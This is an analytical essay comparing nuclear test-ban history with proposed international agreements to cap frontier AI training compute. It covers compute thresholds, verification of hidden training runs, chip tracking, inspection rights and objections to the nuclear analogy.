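An act of Congress would bind only developers within reach of American courts, so it would not answer the argument that rivals will carry on. Several researchers have therefore studied or drafted international agreements on AI. Most of them look to nuclear arms control for models, but they make little use of the test bans. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from five international arrangements, including nuclear inspections and the ban on chemical weapons, but no test ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how past treaties end, from the naval limits of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, and also omits the test bans.

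*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft, proposes a halt led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, and they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement. They cite the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 as a precedent for setting a numerical limit in a treaty, and the 1963 treaty as a precedent for first restricting the activities that monitors can check. They say the 1963 treaty left out underground tests because these were hard to detect.

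The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests partly because they were hard to detect, but also because the governments wanted to go on testing. Better monitoring of AI might likewise fail to produce a wider agreement.

### What the draft would allow

The draft limits compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which it counts in arithmetic operations. It has four main rules:

- **Up to 10²² operations:** anyone may train a model without permission.
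- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** the developer must report the run in advance and open its code and data to review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- **Above 10²⁴:** training is banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- **Models that already exist:** developers may not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

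How long a run takes to reach these limits depends on the number of chips:

time in seconds = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

Scher and colleagues measure chips against Nvidia's H100 and assume that each H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice. The largest group of chips an owner could keep outside a monitored facility is 16, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² operations in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The same calculation gives the other times in the table.

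| H100 chips | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

A hobbyist with 16 chips would need to run them for two years to break the ban, but a large data centre could break it in an afternoon. The draft therefore requires governments to register every group of more than 16 chips within 120 days and to monitor it.

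The ban would prevent anyone from training new models on the scale of some that people already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴. The owners of these models could keep running them.

### Compute compared with yield

Yield and compute are both stand-ins for what governments want to limit. Governments could use seismometers to estimate the yield of an underground test, but not to determine how good the weapon was. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by their abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly adopts compute because AI safety is too poorly understood for a treaty to depend on judging whether a particular model is safe.

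The proposed AI limit is much stricter than the 1974 limit, which let most underground testing continue. The AI limit is below the scale of models that were already in use when the draft appeared.

Engineers can also get round both limits by doing more with less. McNamara thought that smaller underground tests were enough to check bomb designs of ten megatons or more. In AI, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a fixed limit would allow steadily better models:

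equivalent compute today = limit × 3^(years)

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, after five years a model of the same capability will take 243 (3⁵) times fewer operations. A developer who kept within 10²⁴ operations could then train a model as capable as one that now takes 2.4 × 10²⁶. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Finke therefore concludes that a limit on compute would not pause AI development.

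For this reason the draft also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. No test ban went that far, and the American government won support for the 1963 treaty partly by promising its weapons laboratories more money. The research ban would be the hardest part of the draft to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview, but they admit that a new approach to AI might need only a handful of people and ordinary computers.

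A secret training run could also matter far more than a secret nuclear test. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs thought the Soviet Union could make only minor progress by cheating. A nuclear test provides information about a weapon, whereas a training run produces the model itself, which its owner can copy. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a mass nuclear exchange. If they are right, an AI agreement needs much better verification than any test ban has had.

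One of the draft's assumptions is also out of date. The draft concentrates on training because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. It says that once models could do a large part of that research, an agreement would have to control their use as well. Amodei now says that AI is increasingly able to build its successors. By the draft's reasoning, inspectors would have to know what a company's models are doing as well as what the company is training.

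### Finding a hidden training run

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, written largely under contract to OpenAI, Baker (2023) makes an early and fairly hopeful comparison between nuclear arms control and AI treaties. Baker finds that the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure. The test ban network, planned to have 300 sensor stations, detected all six North Korean tests. Baker also finds no clear and prominent violation of a test ban, although a suspected explosion in 1979 remains in dispute. That second finding is fair only if one sets aside the radioactive debris that escaped from underground tests and crossed borders.

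An AI training run gives off no signal comparable to the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test, so Baker focuses on the chips, which few companies can make and which could carry tamper-evident logs of their activity. Governments would first need a way to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a modest inspection system that they could later expand. Baker argues that, with those preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones that nuclear inspectors have managed.

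Among later work, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* separates the task of locating computers from that of checking that known ones are not carrying out a large training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification and cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. That treaty has no formal verification, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme.

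Large groups of computers are the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because satellites can see its buildings, power lines and waste heat. They think intelligence agencies can probably find 10,000 chips too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. But someone could break the proposed ban with 1,000 chips in 12 days, so a serious violation might take place in a building that nobody notices.

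Negotiators faced a similar gap in 1960, and the United States proposed to ban only the underground tests that instruments could identify. An AI limit based on that principle would be very loose. If monitoring from outside can reliably find only sites with at least 10,000 chips, a hidden site just below that size could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, or 85 times the draft's limit.

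A tighter limit depends on tracking the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Older chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Inspectors would also have to find out what registered data centres are being used for. Training needs much faster connections between chips than answering customers' questions does, so slow cables could make large training runs impractical. But slow cables would not show inspectors whether a model was answering customers or doing AI research. Remote monitoring built into chips might help, but a secure version would probably take two to five years to develop, according to the draft, which relies on resident inspectors until then.

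For suspicious sites elsewhere, the draft allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country, the number that Washington usually requested in the early 1960s. Each inspection needs the consent of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The West refused to give the Soviet Union much the same veto over test ban inspections. The draft also lets both countries investigate independently and, as a last resort, attack data centres that threaten to produce superintelligence. The 1963 treaty gave a country little recourse besides withdrawal if another party broke it. The threat of attack might deter cheating, but it would also make a false alarm much more dangerous.

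Seismology improved after 1963, which made a test ban easier to police, but an AI pause may become harder to police over time. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that this would happen because each country would keep adding computing power. In Gan's model, two countries pause when one is six months ahead. If the country behind cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it cheats after two years of growth in computing power, it needs only 5.7 months, which leaves its rival less time to find out and respond.

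A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. In the main example this happens when the warning time drops below 6.9 months, nearly 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed costs and growth rates, so they are not forecasts. The general point is more convincing, and it weakens the case for long pauses, such as the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Limits on chip production, which the draft permits, would slow the decline in warning time.

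### Whether a partial agreement would lead to more

Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors, then covered all declared nuclear sites. They gained powers to look for hidden sites after the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had nearly built a bomb in secret, next door to buildings they had been inspecting. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

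This history is encouraging about inspection but offers less evidence about whether governments will widen a ban. The network for detecting nuclear tests grew even though the comprehensive test ban treaty never took effect. Engineers could add sensors without every government's approval, but a wider ban needed ratification by countries that wanted to remain free to test.

An AI agreement could stall in the same way if its first stage removed the danger that frightened people most. Scher and colleagues outline a gradual path that begins with declarations and information sharing. One early step is a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. If governments kept that promise, the public might well relax while developers went on building more capable models, much as concern faded in the United States after 1963. A register of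 chips would reassure fewer people, but a later limit on training could not work without one. Scher and colleagues also warn that moving in stages gives governments time to hide chips.

Finke would limit compute for five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If governments could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. The test ban's history is a good argument for such a deadline, because the 1963 treaty set no date for the promised full ban, and talks on one made serious progress only after governments accepted a target date in 1995. But the partial ban remained in force when governments failed to agree on a full ban. Under Finke's plan, a failure to agree could end the limits altogether, which would give more bargaining power to any government that wanted the limits to end. A fixed date would also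 give developers time to prepare to rush ahead once the limits ended.

Both proposals let a country withdraw over "extraordinary events", the phrase negotiators settled on in Moscow in 1963, but they also differ on how much notice it must give. Finke suggests four months, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond to an outsider who was catching up. Scher and colleagues want 12 months, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. A government that has decided to race is unlikely to comply, so in practice this requirement depends on the threat of force.

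### Objections to the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. A common criticism of the analogy is that private companies build AI, whereas governments owned the bombs and the test sites. But governments can regulate companies. International inspectors already check privately owned nuclear power stations, and American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Companies will lobby against limits, as the weapons laboratories did. An AI agreement would need domestic laws behind it, which makes limits harder to impose but not impossible.

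AI's wide civilian use is a more serious problem. The 1963 treaty also banned peaceful nuclear explosions, but few people missed them apart from some engineers who had hoped to use them to dig canals. AI has uses throughout the economy, and a halt would give up benefits that nobody can fully predict. The draft would keep existing models running and allow specialised ones, but it acknowledges that the world would still lose some of these benefits. Governments would have to be much more frightened of AI than they were of fallout before they accepted that loss. In 2023 Baker thought governments would probably be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security tended to be a relatively low priority.

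Critics also stress that AI is digital and hard to detect. This is less true of large training runs, which need expensive physical chips and data centres. But a finished model is a file that someone can copy without leaving a trace that other countries could detect, so the later use of a stolen or hidden model is harder to catch.

Disagreement about AI's risks is a weaker objection to international limits. The three governments signed the test ban in 1963 while scientists still disagreed about fallout, and they did so partly for reasons unrelated to health. An AI agreement could likewise attract governments that worry about different things, such as cyberattacks, unemployment or a rival's lead.

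Such an agreement would also have to look fair to countries outside the leading group. Hatz cites research on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China made a similar complaint about the 1963 treaty. The draft AI agreement gives the United States and China vetoes that other countries would lack, at least at first, so it is open to the same complaint.

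Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, help identify policies that will not work and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not justify copying a particular treaty. A yield limit worked because outsiders could estimate yields from a distance with seismometers, so anyone who proposes a compute limit has to explain how outsiders would check compute use.
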